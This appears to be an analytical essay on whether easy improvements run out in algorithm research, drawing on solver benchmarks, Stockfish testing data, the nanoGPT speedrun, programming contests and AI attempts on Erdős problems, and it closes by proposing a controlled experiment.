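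Recent speedups have been uneven. Gurobi 9.1 made the main linear programming methods 15% to 29% faster, version 13.0 gained only 0.6% overall, and version 14.0 made the default combination of methods 23% faster. Huang and colleagues describe PDHG, a family of algorithms from outside the traditional methods that suits graphics processors and does well on some extremely large problems. Gurobi 14.0 also uses PDHG to help find solutions to mixed integer problems. If these newer methods bring another burst of progress, it will be the second since people first declared linear programming mature.

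### SAT solvers on equal hardware

SAT solvers have no comparable release-by-release record. The best-known test is the "time leap challenge" by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), who got both old computers and old programs running again. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), solvers from 2019 running on hardware from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Over those two decades, better algorithms therefore helped about as much as better computers.

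The size of that improvement depends on how much faster computers became. Erdil and colleagues assumed that hardware doubled in speed every two years, or about 1,000-fold over twenty years. But when Koch and colleagues ran the same optimisation code on a Pentium III from around 2000 and on a modern processor, the modern machine was about 20 times faster. Modern processors have several cores, which old single-threaded programs cannot use. If the same factor applies to SAT solvers, their algorithms also improved about 20-fold. That would be a doubling every 4.6 years instead of every two, close to the top of Grace's range from competition data. It would also cut the simple ratio of efficiency growth to author growth from 4.2 to about 1.8.

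Neither version of the estimate can show whether the easy gains ran out, because comparing two dates gives only an average rate. A 20-fold gain over twenty years could mean steady growth of 16% a year, or a 15-fold gain in the first decade and only a 1.3-fold gain in the second. Telling these apart requires testing solvers from the years in between. The SAT Museum, a project by Armin Biere and colleagues, makes this possible by collecting past solvers and adapting them to run on current machines.

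Counting solved problems would still be an imperfect measure of efficiency. In Koch's data on mixed integer problems, raising the time limit for the old solvers from two hours to 24 let them finish only 14 more problems. A 12-fold speed-up may therefore add few problems to the count, so the count could grow more slowly even if efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

### Stockfish and the simple ratio

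Stockfish has the best record of effort. Its developers submit proposed changes to Fishtest, a network of computers that plays games to check whether each change helps. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day, and they used 255 measurements of the program's efficiency over roughly a decade from 2013.

Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives returns (r) of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole Jones law to the data, they estimated β at 0.476, λ at 0.392 and r at only 0.825 (standard error 0.15), which means the simple ratio was almost three times too high.

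The ratio equals r only when efficiency and effort have both settled into steady growth, and in Stockfish's case they had not. At the fitted values, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of 0.825 × 23%, or 19% a year. Stockfish was improving nearly three times as fast, presumably because many easy improvements remained when the record began.

Stockfish's growth would take a long time to settle to its steady rate. Once growth is fairly close to that rate, the remaining gap shrinks each year by about λ times the growth in effort. For Stockfish this is 0.392 × 23%, or 9% a year, so the gap halves about every eight years. If Stockfish had followed the fitted law exactly for ten years while averaging 55%, its growth would have started at about 164% a year and ended at about 30%, still well above the steady rate of 19%.

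Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio becomes accurate when effort keeps rising and λ is large. A larger λ speeds up the adjustment. If λ and β were both five times as large, r would be the same, but the gap would halve about every eighteen months. The ratio is therefore least reliable in young fields with heavy crowding, where forecasters are also most likely to lack a better estimate. The error could reverse a forecast about fully automated AI research, where progress accelerates only if returns are above 1.

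The evidence for depletion is fairly strong if the Jones law is the right model, since the estimate of β is about seven standard errors above zero. There is also some evidence that testing affects progress (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and found that the remaining data were about 16 times as likely under it as under a version in which effort had no effect. They call this only a slight advantage. Part of the link between testing and progress may also arise because developers ran more tests when they expected bigger gains. Epoch AI still gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than those for the four other software fields, because it is based on far more data.

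The number of tests may also understate how fast effort grew. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many games, so each test may require more computing time as improvements get smaller. Progress per unit of effort would then have fallen even more than progress per test.

### The 2020 jump

In 2020, Stockfish's efficiency jumped when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The technique, called NNUE, came from programs that play shogi, so this was a case of spillover, though Stockfish's testers still had to adapt and tune it.

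Erdil and colleagues' model allowed for occasional large jumps, but jumps as big as this one were uncommon in their simulations. They also made sure this jump fell in the data they used for fitting. Otherwise, the comparison on the remaining data would have depended mostly on which version of the model happened to make large jumps more likely.

The model treats the jump as good luck in Stockfish's own research. If the jump actually came from outside, it added efficiency late in the record that the program's own tests had not produced, so the fit would make the later years look more productive than they were and probably underestimate depletion. An ideal analysis would estimate β separately before and after 2020, though each estimate would have fewer data. Separate estimates could also show whether NNUE brought a new supply of easy improvements, as Karmarkar's method did for linear programming,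 or just a single large gain.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is much younger than the other fields, and its fixed target and public list of records make progress easy to follow. The last column gives the average cut in training time per record set since the previous row.

| Date | Record number | Training time | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 | 45 minutes | |
| November 2024 | 12 | 5.0 minutes | 18% |
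| January 2025 | 20 | 3.0 minutes | 6% |
| Spring 2026 | 77 | 1.4 minutes | 1.3% |

The gains per accepted change have shrunk greatly, and overall progress has slowed too. The record time halved about three times in the first six months, but only about once in the fifteen months or so after January 2025, even though records arrived more often. Contestants may have begun submitting improvements one at a time instead of in bundles, but that alone would make each record smaller without slowing overall progress.

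Low-hanging fruit would produce this pattern, but some of the early gains came from borrowed techniques. The two large cuts from those techniques both came in the first six months. The slowdown therefore reflects both the depletion of the contest's own ideas and the end of a backlog of techniques to borrow, much as the solver record did after CPLEX 6.5.

The list names the people behind each record, but it leaves out those who tried and failed, and it doesn't show how long anyone worked. A drop in effort is unlikely to explain the slowdown, because records came more often, though a very small improvement may take little work to find and submit.

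### Which records show depletion?

The table separates linear from mixed integer programming because their histories differ.

| Record | Did efficiency growth slow? | Available measure of effort | Evidence of depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Yes, after a burst from 1988 to 2004 | Authors of papers, up about 7% a year | Fairly strong after the burst, but none before it |
| Mixed integer programming | Yes after the 1990s, unclear since | None, though new companies have joined | Moderate |
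| SAT solvers | Unknown | Authors of papers | None either way |
| Stockfish | Yes, according to the fitted law | Tests per day | Fairly strong |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Yes, sharply | Names of record-holders | Strong for the slowdown, weaker for its cause |

For the commercial solvers, the most useful missing figure is the number of developers at each company each year, which the companies could supply from their payrolls. SAT solvers lack a yearly record of efficiency, but the old programs needed to build one still exist. Stockfish and the speedrun are public projects, so a researcher could count their active contributors each month. If easy improvements are running out, failed ideas should take up a growing share of the work, but none of these sources would show the hours people spent on them.

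## Testing the claim by sending new effort to old problems

The histories of existing fields don't make clear why people joined or left, and few record how many hours anyone worked. An experimenter can avoid both difficulties by choosing what to work on and fixing the effort in advance. If the same team spends the same time on neglected and well-studied problems, present effort and crowding are equal by design, so any consistent difference in the gains must come from the problems themselves.

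If the low-hanging-fruit argument is right, new effort should produce more frequent and larger gains on the neglected problems, and the difference could be very large. In the earlier example, a problem could need anywhere from 1 hour to a million hours, with every doubling equally likely to contain the solution. Another 100 hours has about a 21% chance of solving it if people have already spent 10 hours without success, but only about a 0.2% chance if they have already spent 10,000.

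DeepMind brought new effort to an old problem, computer Go, but this was a single game, so there was no second group to compare it with. A few programming contests and some recent AI runs on hundreds of problems come closest to a full experiment.

### Two weeks on an immunology problem

Each immune cell builds the gene for its antibodies by joining segments from a small stock, with random insertions, deletions and mutations. Researchers who sequence these genes have to work out which segments went into each one. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues, 2013) restated this as a puzzle with no biology in it. Contestants received 100,000 strings of letters, each made from three shorter strings, one from each of three known sets, with errors added. They had to find the original three for each string.

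The contest ran for two weeks on TopCoder, a commercial site where programmers compete, with a prize pool of $6,000. It drew 733 participants, of whom 122 submitted code, and none of them was a computational biologist. They reported spending an average of 22 hours each, or 2,684 hours in total, which is about a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

| Program | Accuracy | Time for 1 million sequences |
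|---|---|---|
| MegaBLAST, a widely used general tool | 72% | 4.3 hours |
| idAb, one team's program for this task | 77% | 47 minutes |
| Entries at least as accurate as these tools, on average | up to 80% | 89 seconds |
| The three fastest entries | not given | 16 seconds |

The fastest entries were 178 times as fast as idAb and nearly 1,000 times as fast as MegaBLAST. Accuracy improved less because there was little room for it. Eight entries reached 80%, which is close to the maximum possible because some mutations erase the evidence of which segment a cell used.

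Three computer scientists then reviewed the code and found ten basic techniques in 89 combinations. MegaBLAST used four and idAb used three. Entries that combined more techniques tended to score higher. *Changing the rules of the game*, a commentary on such projects, notes that computational biologists had not tried various techniques that the contestants used. The improvements were therefore easy for competitive programmers, but many came from elsewhere in computing. The contest shows that a neglected problem can yield a large gain quickly, but it does not show how much of that gain was spillover.

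### How far one contest generalises

The contest's main weakness is that the same programmers did not also spend two weeks on a well-studied problem. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether neglect caused the gain. Perhaps 122 skilled programmers would also have sped up a popular sorting library, though a 1,000-fold speedup seems very unlikely.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. MegaBLAST is a general-purpose tool, so the 178-fold gain over idAb is the fairer figure, though even idAb was the work of a single team. Selection may also have affected the result, because the organisers picked a problem they thought would suit a contest. Lakhani and colleagues disclosed that one author worked for TopCoder and another was its paid consultant when they designed the contest.

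*Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* (Blasco, Endres and colleagues, 2019) describes three later contests on the same site. In one, 34 people spent ten days speeding up a program that groups similar antibody sequences. The original took 54 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) to group 100,000 sequences, and the winning entry took 1.8 seconds on one core, a gain of almost 109,000-fold. Translating the original from Python into C++ was enough for about a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from noticing that some families of antibodies never belong in the same group, which made most comparisons unnecessary.

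The other two contests produced smaller gains. In one, entrants tried to speed up searches of a database of gene activity. The median entry was 23 times as fast as the existing program, but Blasco and colleagues attribute about 70% of the speedup to running on many processor cores at once. In the other, 55 of 88 entrants predicted gene activity better than the standard method, by up to 50%. When the organisers used the winner's predictions, they found no significant improvement in the biological analysis the predictions were meant to help.

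Four published successes can't show how often such contests fail. They also cover a narrow class of problem, because a contest needs a score that a computer can calculate and a task that outsiders can understand. Problems like that may have more easy gains than most.

### AI systems on many problems at once

AI makes it much easier to apply similar effort to many problems. Most examples so far come from mathematics, where a problem is usually either solved or not, so they can be used to test whether neglected problems are easier, but not how fast efficiency grows.

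In 2025, Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. In this system, language models write programs, test them and revise the best ones. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of the problems and improved on it in about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a larger trial on 67 problems, in which the system matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

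AlphaEvolve also searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) of 54 different sizes, and improved on the best known method for 14 of them, or 26%. Matrix multiplication is heavily studied, so this doesn't suggest that neglected problems improved more often. The most noted improvement was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969. But people have presumably studied some of the other sizes less, and no system could improve on a method that is already optimal.

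OpenAI's release of October 2026 was far larger. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. Each group contains a solution to a problem or progress on one, so the model had some success on roughly 9% of the problems. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing.

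This is close to the right kind of experiment, but the overall figures don't separate neglected problems from well-studied ones. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 problems were neglected. The model would have 372 successes if it succeeded on 12% of those and 1.2% of the others, but also if it succeeded on 9.3% of both groups, in which case neglect would make no difference. Telling these cases apart requires a list of all the problems OpenAI tried, including the failures, with a measure of how much work people had already done on each.

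### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions. Some became famous, but others went almost unread in his papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom (not the economist Bloom cited earlier) began collecting them on a website. He expected the list to contain low-hanging fruit. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes his hope that modern techniques would solve many of the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

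Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who tracks AI's contributions to the list, has a similar view. According to The Decoder, he argues that when AI solves a problem that was open for fifty years, the most likely explanation is that nobody had seriously tried it. Tao has also noticed that the more of the work AI does, the simpler the solution tends to be. He attributes this partly to selection, since people can easily run AI on a long list of obscure problems, many of which have simple answers.

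Some of the answers already existed. On Christmas Day 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that problem 397 matches a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. The first generally accepted case of AI solving one of the problems on its own was problem 728, in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that a volunteer with a good record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found nothing.

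The same two enthusiasts found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they described a problem as unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. Specialists may likewise give up on a tractable problem because of its reputation for difficulty.

The count of solved problems has risen quickly, but it includes more than new solutions. In October 2025 the site listed 685 open problems out of 1,105, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). By August 2026 it listed 652 open and 565 solved. The number of problems no longer open therefore rose by about 145 in nine months, or about 16 a month, compared with fewer than six a month from January 2024 to August 2025. But the site also added more than 100 problems over the same period, and some of these may already have been solved. Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 problems into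 the solved column since October, mostly by finding already published solutions.

The number of problems attempted is known for two runs by Google DeepMind. The first, in January 2026, took 700 problems marked as open, solved four and found existing solutions to nine more. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because it counts solutions found in the literature along with new proofs, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open. The second run, in May, resolved 9 of 353 formal statements for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that these nine statements belonged to only seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved four of those problems.

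These low rates are evidence against the idea that neglected problems are generally easy. The AI systems of early 2026 failed on nearly every problem, even though many on the list were obscure. The rates also don't show whether obscure problems are easier than well-studied ones, because the solved problems will be mostly obscure if most of the attempts were on obscure ones.

### The same models on two sets of problems

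The best comparison so far comes from two sets of open problems on which the research group Epoch AI tested some of the same models. In both, the model had a fixed budget and had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. Adamczewski and Bloom used 68 conjectures from the Erdős list, chosen because they seemed the most difficult and interesting of those still open. Mathematicians had studied most of these heavily. The first column of results below comes from a random sample of 100 of the 492 conjectures.

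| Model | Little-studied conjectures, $200 each | Prominent Erdős conjectures, $300 each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | not tested | 3% |

A model that fails 68 times out of 68 very likely has a true success rate below about 4.3% on problems like the Erdős ones. The same models were therefore at least ten times as successful on the little-studied conjectures, with a smaller budget.

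The cost per solution shows a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the full 492 conjectures with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Even if every failure used the whole $50, each solution cost about $130. For GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution on the Erdős set.

This fits the low-hanging-fruit argument, but the two sets differ in more than past effort. Thomas Bloom picked the Erdős problems partly because they seemed difficult. The number-sequence conjectures, by contrast, were chosen by an AI model that had been asked for ones that were not famous and looked like good candidates for automated proof. Some of these conjectures may also contain translation errors that make them easier than intended. By August 2026, people had been trying AI on the Erdős problems for most of a year, and those still open were the ones it had failed to solve.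 The true effect of past effort is probably a good deal smaller than it appears from the table.

In the number-sequence set, the share of conjectures solved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in Adamczewski's spending limit. Going from $1 to $10 therefore adds about as many solutions as going from $10 to $100, for a tenth of the extra money. This supports another part of the argument, because Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty predicts the same pattern and the experimenters controlled the effort themselves.

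### When well-studied problems fall

By late October 2026, Epoch AI (2026) listed 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures as solved, by AI or by people. That is a quarter of a set of hard, famous problems, solved in about three months. Nobody limited the budgets, so the figure isn't comparable with the 3% in the table, but it shows that some of these problems were still within reach after decades of attention.

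One of the problems dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how tightly one can pack whole numbers if every selection of them must have a different sum. GPT-6 Astra disproved his conjecture for $405. It also disproved the conjecture in problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, in all six of its attempts, one of which cost only $47. Adamczewski and Bloom describe this second disproof as elementary.

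An old problem may have an easy solution in a direction that few people searched. Erdős and his co-authors suspected the opposite of the answer that was found for problem 74. Mathematicians also generally believed his 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, until an OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026 with tools from a distant branch of mathematics. If nearly all past effort went into proving a statement, the search for a counterexample can remain little studied, and a count of papers on the problem would not show this.

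Algorithm research has its own examples from late 2026. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the matrices, and decades of work had lowered the best known value from 3 to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible value is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two very large n×n matrices would then take about n^2.25 steps, and no method could do better.

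OpenAI's model also found a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. People had long used methods that take about n log n steps for n measurements. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports a proof that about n√(log n) steps are enough and that no method can use fewer in the standard model of such calculations. In linear programming, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes the first efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Huiberts calls finding such a method one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

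These results are evidence against using a field's age to predict what a new kind of researcher will find there. They are weaker evidence against the claim that little-studied fields yield gains more often for the same effort, because that claim allows for some gains in old fields, and a list of famous successes leaves out the failed attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on problems without progress for at least a decade, each of which had cost less than $2,000. But Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

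Neglected problems should also have less of an advantage when the searcher is more capable. In the apple-picking comparison, suppose two trees have fruit spread evenly up to 10 metres. People have picked everything below 3 metres on the old tree and nothing on the new one. A picker who can reach 4 metres finds four times as much fruit on the new tree as on the old one. A picker who can reach 9 metres finds only 1.5 times as much on the new tree, and now finds plenty on the old one too. This could be why AI's early successes were mostly on obscure problems, while its later successes include famous ones.

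New effort may also use up the supply of good open problems quickly. In September 2026, Tao warned that people were mining such problems "in a non-renewable fashion" and that they could become scarce (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Faster in theory and faster in practice

The results on matrices and the Fourier transform are asymptotic, meaning they describe how the number of steps grows as the input gets very large. They leave out constant factors, even though these can determine which program is faster in practice. For example, a method might always need a thousand extra steps for each one in the formula.

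For matrices with a million rows, reducing the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps about fivefold, if the constant factors are equal. Most programs use neither method, so it may be more relevant to compare the new method with the ordinary one, which takes about n³ steps. If the new method's constant factor were a million times larger than the ordinary method's, the new method would be faster only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, which have more than 10^16 entries each.

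The possible speedup from the Fourier result is even smaller. With a million measurements, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method can be at most about 4.5 times as fast if the constant factors are equal. A constant factor five times larger would make it slower. The linear programming result is a worst-case guarantee, but commercial solvers compete on typical cases, where existing methods already do well.

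In the immunology contest, by contrast, the running time of the winning programs still grew in proportion to the number of sequences, as it did for the old tools. Sherry and Thompson's rule counts only improvements in how the number of steps grows, so a 1,000-fold speed-up would not have counted as progress. A fair test has to apply the same measure to every problem. For efficiency, that measure should be the computation a real program needs on inputs of a realistic size.

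### The missing experiment

A proper test would draw problems at random from a large pool. Mathematics already has suitable pools, such as the collection described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which includes Erdős problems, number-sequence conjectures and questions from research papers, all stated in Lean. For algorithms, the pool could combine Sherry and Thompson's textbook families with tasks that have working programs but little published research.

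Before any work began, judges would score how much attention each problem had received. They could count the papers, the partial results and the people known to have tried the problem. Adamczewski counted the works that cite each number sequence, but he warns that a paper can cite a sequence without engaging with the conjecture about it. The judges should also record how difficult each problem looks, so that a later analysis can separate the effects of difficulty and neglect.

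Every problem would then get the same budget, system and instructions, and the researchers would publish every failure. For mathematics, they would search the literature again after each success, because of cases like problem 333. For algorithms, they would follow the same rules on tuning and hardware as in the ideal comparison between fields.

The test is affordable. If the true success rates were 30% on neglected problems and 10% on well-studied ones, trying about 62 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At $300 per problem, that would cost about $37,000. Detecting a difference between 10% and 5% would take about 435 of each and cost up to $261,000. For comparison, Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts on the 68 Erdős conjectures cost more than $220,000 in total.

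Even this design would not fully remove endogeneity, because the neglected problems may differ in ways that no judge can score. Researchers can't randomly assign the effort that problems have already received, but they can randomly assign more effort before measuring gains. For example, they could take 200 neglected algorithm problems, each with about 1,000 hours of earlier work, and spend 3,000 more hours on each of 100 chosen at random. They could then spend another 1,000 hours on each of the 200 problems and measure only the gains from this second round.

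If easy improvements run out, the 100 problems left out of the first round should improve more in the second. Kortum's search model predicts a total of about 69 new records for those problems and about 22 for the others. If easy improvements don't run out, the two groups should improve at about the same rate. A backlog of borrowed techniques could produce the same gap, so the teams would also have to record where each improvement came from.
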